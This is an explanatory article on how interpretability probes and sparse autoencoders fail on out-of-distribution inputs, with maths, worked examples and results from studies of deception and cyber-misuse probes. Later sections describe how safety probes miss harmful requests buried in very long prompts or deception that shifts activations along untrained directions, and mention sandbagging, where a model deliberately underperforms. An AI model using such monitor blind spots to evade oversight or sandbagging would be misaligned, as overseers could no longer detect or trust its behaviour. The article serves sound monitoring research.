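# How interpretability probes and sparse autoencoders behave on out-of-distribution inputs

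## Probes, feature dictionaries and the meaning of "out of distribution"

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and scores some property of the text or image being processed, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the same internal activity and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, many of which people can describe in a phrase. Researchers fit both on ordinary data, because they have plenty of it, but often want to use them on unusual data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch cyber-offensive prompts to its Gemini models, and reports that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones.

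Such inputs are usually called "out of distribution" (OOD). The term is incomplete unless the distribution is specified, because a prompt can be routine for the network but quite unlike anything in the training data of the probe or SAE attached to it.

### Activations and linear probes

A transformer, the standard type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the rest of the computation as communication through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream holds the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, though in a vision model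 the unit may be an image patch instead of a token. In large models, an activation can contain tens of thousands of numbers. The stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful, so probes and SAEs look for directions.

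A linear probe is one direction and an offset. For an activation x it computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights as long as x and b is a single number. The weights come from labelled examples. In logistic regression, the commonest recipe, the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this recipe on the activation at a sentence's last token, with a penalty on ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes a more direct route: w is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones, and the threshold sits halfway between the two classes' mean scores. The two recipes can produce different directions from the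 same data, and probes that agree on their training examples need not agree far away from them.

A prompt has many tokens, but the user of a probe usually wants one verdict. The baseline linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages w·x over all tokens, adds b, applies σ and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Averaging causes no problems on short prompts, but on a very long one it can leave little of the signal from a brief harmful passage.

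Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted them at many layers of frozen image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed around a room. Each probe measures how well a linear boundary separates the classes at its layer, without affecting the network. On ResNet-50, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured. The thermometer comparison is limited because a thermometer stays calibrated from room to room, while a probe is calibrated only on its labelled sample. Low probe error also doesn't prove that the network has learned the property. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

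### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to name a property in advance and label examples of it. SAEs need neither step, but they rely on two assumptions, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second is that networks represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both assumptions hold, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, called the dictionary, which one can try to learn from activations alone.

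The SAE has two layers. The encoder gives each feature i a strength,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the dictionary and b is here a learned vector. Training minimises, on average over activations,

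‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty that grows with feature strength, which pushes the SAE to use few features. The penalty multiplies each fᵢ by the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore unexplained even on ordinary text.

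SAE variants differ mainly in how they determine which features are active. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, a feature is active whenever its encoder score exceeds zero. The penalty applies only during training, and nothing caps the number of active features afterwards. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each activation, setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists among the replacements for plain ReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower scores become zero.

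These choices affect how a dictionary responds to unusual inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls ReLU activation "absolute" because a feature's state depends only on its own score. The same holds for JumpReLU, as defined above. TopK activation is "relative" because a feature with a positive score becomes inactive if k others score higher. Something unfamiliar in an input can therefore switch off a familiar feature in a TopK dictionary without changing that feature's score. It can also increase the number of active features in a ReLU dictionary, whereas a TopK dictionary has at most k active features for any input.

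### Feature labels

Training an SAE produces numbered feature directions without names. To label a feature, researchers run a sample of inputs through the network and the SAE, collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they share. The resulting phrase is the feature label. Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) work with image classifiers. They give GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to state the common visual pattern or theme.

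A feature's label needs to be scored separately. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a description fits the texts that activate the feature, from 0 (irrelevant throughout) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). This measures specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. It misses texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, because the sample includes only activating texts. Other scoring methods give a model the label and ask it to predict which new texts will activate the feature, which also tests whether the feature activates when the concept is present. Both kinds of score measure the label's fit on a particular sample of inputs. Templeton and colleagues' rubric also includes a reference distribution, since it defines irrelevance "relative to the base distribution of the internet".

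### Measures

Reconstruction error, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², is the most direct measure of an SAE, but it is poorly suited to comparisons across layers because activations differ in size from layer to layer. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) reports results for one SAE at each of eight layers of a language model. The error rises from 0.128 at layer 1 to 1.673 at layer 8, yet the reconstruction is closer in direction to the activation at layer 8 (cosine similarity 0.828) than at layer 1 (0.705). The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for scale. It divides the total squared error by the squared error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. "Explained variance" is 1 − FVU.

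L0 is the number of features active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. It should be reported with the FVU, since an SAE can nearly always improve its reconstruction by activating more features.

Loss recovered asks whether the reconstruction preserves what the rest of the network needs. One replaces the activation at a layer with x̂, lets the later layers run, and records how much worse the network predicts the next token; *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) applies this substitution to the small language model GPT-2 Small. To turn the damage into a percentage, one compares it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

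(loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − loss of the untouched network).

These measures can rank dictionaries differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two dictionaries trained on equally small amounts of data. The one trained on a random selection recovered more of the loss (0.972 against 0.944), but the other used fewer features (an L0 of 1,371 against 1,861) and its labels had a slightly higher automated score (0.666 against 0.659).

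The standard measure for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that each threshold gives one true positive rate and one false positive rate, and that the area summarises these rates across all thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though some papers multiply by 100. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can keep its AUROC under a distribution shift and still fail in use. For example, if the shift raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a probe with a fixed threshold will flag more harmless inputs.

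### Four distributions

For a single classifier, Yang and colleagues use the obvious meaning of "in distribution", which is drawn from the distribution of the classifier's training data. Interpretability tools stack several fitted components, each with its own data. The network is trained on a corpus, including any fine-tuning data. The dictionary learns to reconstruct the network's activations on a set of texts. The probe is trained on labelled examples, which are typically far fewer; *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses 10,000 per concept. The feature labels are written from a sample that need not match the dictionary's training data.

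Sometimes a dictionary's training data is nearly the same as the network's. *GPT and Prejudice* trains its dictionaries on the network's own training dataset, but first discards sentences shorter than five words or longer than sixty, so a three-word sentence is in distribution for the network but out of distribution for the dictionary. The gap is much larger in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which trains a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o base model on pre-training documents, then applies it to post-trained versions of that model on chat conversations, so both the text and the network differ from those used to train the dictionary.

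Chat text is the clearest example. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU dictionaries on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a large corpus that they treat as web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then tested each dictionary on both kinds of text.

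| Dictionary trained on | Text given | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.81% | 97.11% | 0.280 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.42% | 95.07% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.16% | 96.18% | 0.390 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.15% | 93.66% | 0.616 |

Conversations are ordinary input for a chat model but out of distribution for the web-trained dictionary attached to it. On them, more of the dictionary's features become active, yet the reconstruction gets worse, although extra features would normally improve it. The reverse also holds for the chat-trained dictionary on web text. Loss recovered understates the change because its baseline is replacing the activation with zeros, which the table implies adds roughly 10 to the loss. Almost any reconstruction scores in the nineties against that baseline, but the added loss on chat text is 29%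 higher with the web dictionary than with the chat one. The experiment covers one small model, one dictionary per dataset and only 20 test passages per average, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

That experiment kept the network fixed, whereas *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) changed the text and the network in separate steps. The team trained TopK dictionaries on six base models (models before instruction tuning) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, using web-style pre-training text. Giving the base model chat text raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching to its chat-tuned version, still on chat text, added another 2–3%. If the 5% means percentage points, it is close to the 5.4-point fall for the web dictionary in the table. In both experiments, unfamiliar text made reconstruction moderately worse,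 and in *Feature Drift* it had a larger effect than changing the network.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with almost no degradation at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data, which would make the base and chat versions more similar. That explains the second step better than the first, since the Qwen dictionaries were trained on the same web-style text as the others. A dictionary's input is activations, and the distance between two kinds of text in activation space depends on the network that processes them.

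### Changes of form and changes of content

Inputs can also be unusual in different ways. Yang and colleagues separate covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the set of possible labels doesn't, from semantic shift, in which the labels change too, usually because a new class appears. Arora, Huang and He (2021) draw a similar distinction for text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They split the representation of an input into background features, whose distribution is the same for every label, and semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label. When a sentiment classifier moves from film reviews to book reviews, the background features shift ("movie" gives way to "book") while the words of praise stay much the same. When a user asks a flight-booking system for meal vouchers, the semantic features shift.

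An input can be out of distribution in its form or in its content. Typos, another language or a much longer prompt change the form, while a concept absent from the training data changes the content. The distinction depends on the task. Translating a prompt into French changes only the form for a probe that detects cyber misuse, but it changes the content for a probe that identifies languages. A feature dictionary has no task labels, so a content change most naturally means an input whose concept has no direction of its own among the dictionary's features.

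A feature can remain active for the same concept even when the form of the input changes drastically. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, but their Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. They chose that feature for its clear interpretation, so the example shows that such transfer happens but gives little evidence of how often.

Real shifts tend to mix the two. Conversations differ from web pages in tone, layout and subject matter, and the figures in the table above do not show how much each contributes. Kissane and colleagues did remove one difference in form by putting the web text in the same chat format as the conversations.

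The distinction matters in practice because a method can detect one kind of shift and miss the other. Arora and colleagues compared two signals for flagging unusual texts, a classifier's low confidence and the low probability a language model assigns to the text. Classifier confidence did better on news stories from unseen categories, with an AUROC of 78.9 against 60.2. Language model probability did better when the change was from one collection of film reviews to another, with 97.9 against 66.2. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports a similar split for a detector that examines how activations change between layers. It outperformed every method it was compared with on background shift but did comparatively poorly on semantic shift. Which method scores best in a test on "OOD data" can therefore depend on the kind of shift in the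 data chosen.

### Score, reconstruction and label

Three questions can be asked of these tools on an unusual input, and they have separate answers.

Whether a probe's score holds on new inputs depends on the probe and its labelled examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truthfulness probes failed even on basic inputs such as negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark's suspicion that such probes track features that only correlate with truth in the training data. AUROC on the new inputs shows whether the probe still ranks them correctly, and the error rate at the original threshold shows whether the probe can be used unchanged.

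How well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations depends mostly on its training data and on any changes to the network since it was trained. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the number of active features (L0) and loss recovered all help assess reconstruction quality. An ordinary probe reads the raw activation, not the SAE's output, so its score may be reliable even where the reconstruction is poor, or unreliable where the reconstruction is good.

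A feature's label can be wrong without affecting any reconstruction measure, because labels are not part of the SAE's equations. Zhang and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect labels to fail on unusual inputs. A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and that region extends without limit, but the label describes only the part that the sampled inputs occupy. The feature can match its label on all of those inputs and still be active across large "blank regions" that contain none of them, where an unusual input may land.

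## What a linear probe computes outside its training data

A linear probe returns a score for every point in activation space, including regions with no training examples. Its formula, s(x) = w·x + b, has no term for the distance between x and the training set. Even for an unusual input, the score depends only on how far the activation x lies along the learned direction w.

### Confidence far from the data

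Moving an activation a distance t along w raises the score by t‖w‖, however large t is. The logistic function σ converts a score of 2 to a probability of 0.88 and a score of 10 to 0.99995. A probe can therefore classify an input with near certainty just because its activation lies far from the decision boundary. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) calls it a fundamental flaw to treat this distance as confidence, because activations with large norms tend to lie far from any given boundary, regardless of the data.

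The linear formula is exactly right when the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and the two distributions have the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is then a linear function of x, which is what logistic regression estimates. Far out on the positive side, both densities are tiny, but the positive one is many times larger, and the probe's output reflects only that ratio. The probability is conditional on the input having come from one of the two distributions, which is in doubt for an out-of-distribution input.

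Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a similar result for whole classifiers. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus an offset on each. As an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1, unless two classes have identical weights in the outermost region. A linear probe is the special case with a single region. Rescaling the scores or rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help, because the distant inputs get the highest confidence. A radial basis function classifier instead sums terms that fade with distance from each training example, so it gives every class about the same probability when an input is far from all of them.

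The theorem needs an unbounded space, and Hein and colleagues point out that image pixels have a fixed range. Activations don't, but a network doesn't produce every possible activation either, so only measurement can show how far along w the activations from real inputs lie. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) notes that batch normalisation bounds the scores of the training set but not necessarily those of test data. The same is true of probe pipelines that standardise activations using training statistics and apply the same rescaling to new samples, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does for its logistic probes.

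### Directions missing from the training data

An input can also be unusual along a direction in which the training activations never varied, and then the probe's score typically doesn't change.

If a linear probe has no offset and is trained with a ridge penalty λ‖w‖², its optimal weight vector w lies in the span of the training activations, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. To see why, split w into w∥, which lies in that span, and w⊥, which is perpendicular to it. The training scores w·xᵢ depend only on w∥, but the penalty is λ‖w∥‖² + λ‖w⊥‖², so a nonzero w⊥ increases the penalty without improving the fit. This is a case of the representer theorem, which *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* (2022) states for penalised linear models in general.

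Gradient descent reaches the same conclusion without a penalty. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is

Σᵢ (σ(sᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of example i and yᵢ is its label, 1 or 0. Each step adds multiples of training activations to w, so a w that starts at zero never leaves their span. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives this argument for linear regression, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends it to a broad range of losses. The starting point matters because training never changes w⊥. A probe that starts from random weights and has no penalty keeps its random w⊥, and its response to unfamiliar directions is then arbitrary.

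An offset narrows the span further. If the offset carries no penalty, the errors σ(sᵢ) − yᵢ sum to zero at the optimum. The ridge solution is

w = (1/2λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(sᵢ)) xᵢ,

and because the errors sum to zero, subtracting the mean activation x̄ from every xᵢ leaves w unchanged. So w lies in the span of the centred activations xᵢ − x̄, which contains only directions in which training examples differ from one another. Gradient descent from zero has the same property if one centres the activations first. A difference of means always has it. If a pipeline also rescales each coordinate, the result holds for the rescaled activations.

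Let w be the probe's weight vector, and let v be a vector perpendicular to every centred training activation. Then w·(x + v) = w·x for any activation x, however long v is. If a new form of deception changes the activations only along v, the probe gives the same score as it would without the deception.

There are many such directions, since n examples differ from one another in at most n − 1 dimensions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use sets of about 1,200 true and false statements, with activations of 8,192 numbers each. They estimate that the effective dimensionality of their data is below 100, so even within the span of the examples, the activations vary very little in most directions. The training data therefore does little to determine the probe's weights in those directions. A weight that made no visible difference in training can greatly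 affect the probe's output on an input that varies strongly in that direction.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that, when the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning the whole network does worse than training a linear probe on directions outside the span of the training data. Fine-tuning changes the features of training inputs more than those of unfamiliar inputs, and the final layer adapts to the changed features.

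### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

Within the span of the training data, several directions may fit the labels equally well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed dividing what a probe can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, which fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but not outside it. True signal predicts the label both within that source and outside it.

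Probes are usually tested on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. This test shows when a probe has fit noise, because patterns peculiar to the training examples don't recur in the held-out ones. Spurious correlations do recur, so a probe that relies on one still scores well. Training on more data from the same source reduces the fitting of noise but leaves a spurious correlation as predictive as before.

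Smith and colleagues built a probe for harmful intent using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the SAE features that best separated the two sets appeared to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. A probe could therefore have scored well on held-out prompts from the same two datasets by treating a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and normalised them before training.

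*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes whose results were entirely explained by a spurious correlation with task format. The probes separated activations from deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly shuffled labels, gave p < 0.0002. However, the model's reasoning behaviour did not vary between the three modes. Cross-validation and permutation tests guard against noise, so neither could have shown that the correlation was spurious.

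Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the distribution where the probe will be used. If harmful requests were never phrased as questions in either the training data or deployment, the question mark would count as true signal in deployment. The training data alone can't show which correlations will hold there.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first represents the concept and equals +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The second represents formatting and equals +3 or −3. In the training data the two coordinates always have the same sign, so every positive example is (1, 3) and every negative example is (−1, −3).

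The difference-of-means probe is w = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), with a threshold of 0. Formatting gets three times the weight of the concept because it differs more between the classes, and it contributes 18 of the 20 points in a positive example's score.

| Inputs | Positive | Negative | Score of positives | Score of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | 20 | −20 |
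| Formatting absent | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Formatting reversed | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | −16 | 16 |
| Training data plus (0, 5) | (1, 8) | (−1, 2) | 50 | 10 |

A held-out set from the same source gives scores of ±20 and a perfect result. Without the formatting cue, the probe still classifies correctly, but its margin has shrunk tenfold and a little random variation can swamp it. For balanced classes with Gaussian scores, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the textbook formula

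AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. Give the formatting coordinate random variation with a standard deviation of 1, which moves the score by 6. In training the gap is 40, so the SNR is 6.7 and AUROC is almost exactly 1. Once the formatting cue is absent, the gap is 4, the SNR is 0.67 and AUROC falls to 0.68.

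When the formatting is reversed, the probe gets every input wrong, and its AUROC is 0. Its confidence remains high, since σ(16) differs from 1 by about one part in ten million. Reversals like this occur in real data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that a language model assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements placing a city in a country, and −0.63 after they inserted the word "not". A probe that had learned from the plain statements to detect probable text would tend to rank the negated ones backwards.

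The table's last row shows threshold drift. Adding (0, 5) to every training activation, as a change of template might do, raises each score by 6 × 5 = 30. AUROC is still 1, but the negatives now score 10, so a threshold at 0 classifies every input as positive. In general, adding a shift v to all activations changes every score by w·v. The shift can therefore cause drift even if it is unrelated to the concept, as long as w·v is not zero.

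Moving the threshold to 30 would fix this probe, but finding the right value requires knowing something about the new data. The average of the unlabelled scores is 30 only if half of the inputs are positive. If only one in a hundred is positive, the average is 10.4, barely above the score of the negatives. With the threshold set there, slight noise would push many negatives over it.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

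Logistic regression would have produced the same failures. The centred training activations all lie on the line through (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so by the span argument w must lie on it too. Any training method that keeps w in the span therefore gives formatting three times as much weight as the concept.

The recipes give different directions once the training data contain exceptions. Suppose one example in ten, in each class, has its formatting reversed. The average formatting of the positives falls from 3 to 2.4, and the difference of means becomes (2, 4.8). A positive with reversed formatting scores 2 − 14.4 = −12.4, so the probe misclassifies examples from its own training set. Logistic regression with little or no penalty corrects these errors because its loss counts each example separately. When the classes are separable, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which here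 is (1, 0) and uses only the concept. A stronger ridge penalty moves the direction back toward the difference of means, and the ridge solution above becomes proportional to that difference as λ grows.

The difference of means can still exclude formatting if the data balance it across the classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that when each positive example has a negative counterpart with the same formatting, subtraction removes whatever the pair has in common. Subtraction doesn't remove a cue that always accompanies the behaviour, because only the positive example has that cue.

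Marks and Tegmark describe a case that favours the difference of means, in which a network represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular. If the unrelated feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of the difference of means, which recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps classification on data like the training set, but it depends on how the unrelated feature varied there.

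In their experiments with three LLaMA-2 models, logistic regression and the difference of means transferred to other datasets about equally well on the larger two, but the difference of means did worse on the smallest. A different test added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements to make the model label them as true. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as true ones, the difference of means from a set of statements about cities scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model, against 0.13 for logistic regression. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. A direction can thus have a larger effect on the model's output without being a better classifier, and these results don't favour either method for unusual inputs in general.

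The angle between two probes also poorly predicts whether they will behave alike on new data. Ordinary cosine similarity weights every dimension equally, even those where the data vary so little that they hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues instead weight the similarity by the covariance of the new data. They find that a probe's AUROC on the new data is almost linear in its weighted similarity to a reference probe trained on that data. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition they tested, but as low as 0.06 with ordinary cosine similarity. For the weighted similarity, R² dropped to 0.79 when the reference was a difference of means instead of a logistic regression. The method needs labelled examples from the new distribution, so it can explain why a probe transfers or fails but can't predict this before those examples are available.

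### Generalisation as a choice of subspace

When several directions fit the training data, one remedy is to restrict which of them the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue that the choice of allowed directions largely determines how robust a probe is. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single set of role-playing scenarios, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses. They tested the probes on three other kinds of deception: a simulated trader's report that may hide insider trading, the same trader's later denial, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

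Their candidate directions were the first 100 principal components of the source activations, which are mutually perpendicular directions in descending order of variance. They first checked whether these components contained the necessary information by training probes on the target data within them. Those probes reached AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, compared with 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 for source-trained probes on the full activations. For each target, the 100 components therefore contained a direction that worked, which the source-trained probe had not found.

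A greedy search then started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while still fitting the probe's weights on source data alone. It stopped after an average of 15 components for the trader's report, 8 for the denial and 14 for sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance did about as well as the search on the denial, where the ordinary probe was already good, but much worse on the other two. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the source probe did no better than using the full activations.

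Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target data. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. GPT-5-mini gave a 3 to a component that the source probe weighted heavily, because it relied on cues such as an explicit "No".

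| Probe | Trader's report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on the trader's report, but only 25% on sandbagging. This result is more relevant in practice because the language model used no target labels. The greedy search used them to choose components, so it is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges. Choosing which of the 100 source-fitted weights to keep is a way of fitting the probe to the target.

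The greedy selections also provide little evidence of a single subspace that transfers to every target. Only five components were selected for more than one target, and random selections of the same sizes would share about four. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and one source dataset, and the team did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour.

Ying and colleagues found broader evidence that a probe can mix general and narrow directions. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. This gave several perpendicular directions that worked across all the kinds. After removing four of these, they could still find directions that classified one kind of truth accurately but did little better than chance on the others. Training a probe on a single kind of truth does not favor the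 general directions over these narrow ones.

Selecting a subspace can help only if the concept and the spurious cue vary at least partly independently in the source data. In the worked example they always vary together, so the training activations have a single principal component, along (1, 3). Discarding it would leave the probe with nothing to use.

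## Tests of probes under distribution shift

Tests of probes on out-of-distribution inputs usually change one property of the data, such as prompt length or the kind of lie, and compare the results with those on held-out data from the original source. Some tests report AUROC and others report errors at a fixed threshold, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 prompts. Only 41 of these were multi-turn attacks, and none were long. To make long test prompts, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

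Each probe's threshold was set on short prompts, so it could not correct for any effect of length on the scores. In choosing the threshold, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
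| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The probes in the table differ mainly in how they pool, or combine, the scores of single tokens. The linear probe in the first row takes their mean. If a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points above the background, it raises the mean of a 500-token prompt by 100 × 10 / 500 = 2 points, but the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001 points.

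Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but lets false alarms accumulate. If each harmless token has a probability of 0.001 of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

This gives 9.5% for 100 tokens and more than 99.99% for 10,000. For a probe to flag only 1% of harmless 900,000-token prompts, its rate per token would have to be about one in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their scores are not independent and the true rate rises more slowly with length. The trend still appears in the results. The probe in the second row, which takes the maximum of a moving average in which each new token has a weight of one half, flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts and 13.55% of long ones.

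An attention probe gives each token a weight proportional to exp(q·y), where q is a learned vector and y is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Suppose q·y is 0 for ordinary tokens and a for each of 100 harmful ones. For the harmful tokens to get half of the total weight, eᵃ must be 9 (a ≈ 2.2) among 900 ordinary tokens, and 9,000 (a ≈ 9.1) among 900,000. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap. In Kramár and colleagues' figures for long prompts, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, although they describe it as prone to false alarms on long prompts.

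A MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own scoring vector, and adds together each head's highest score over all tokens. MultiMax eliminated nearly all misses, but the 20-head version flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, and another version flagged 7.76% of them. Results also varied widely with the random starting weights.

The rolling attention probe, selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated high scores, and taking the maximum prevents a long prompt from diluting a short harmful passage. If token scores were independent and equally weighted, averaging ten of them would divide their standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. A threshold 3 standard deviations above the harmless mean for single tokens would then be about 9.5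 standard deviations above it for windows. The actual reduction in standard deviation is smaller because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated.

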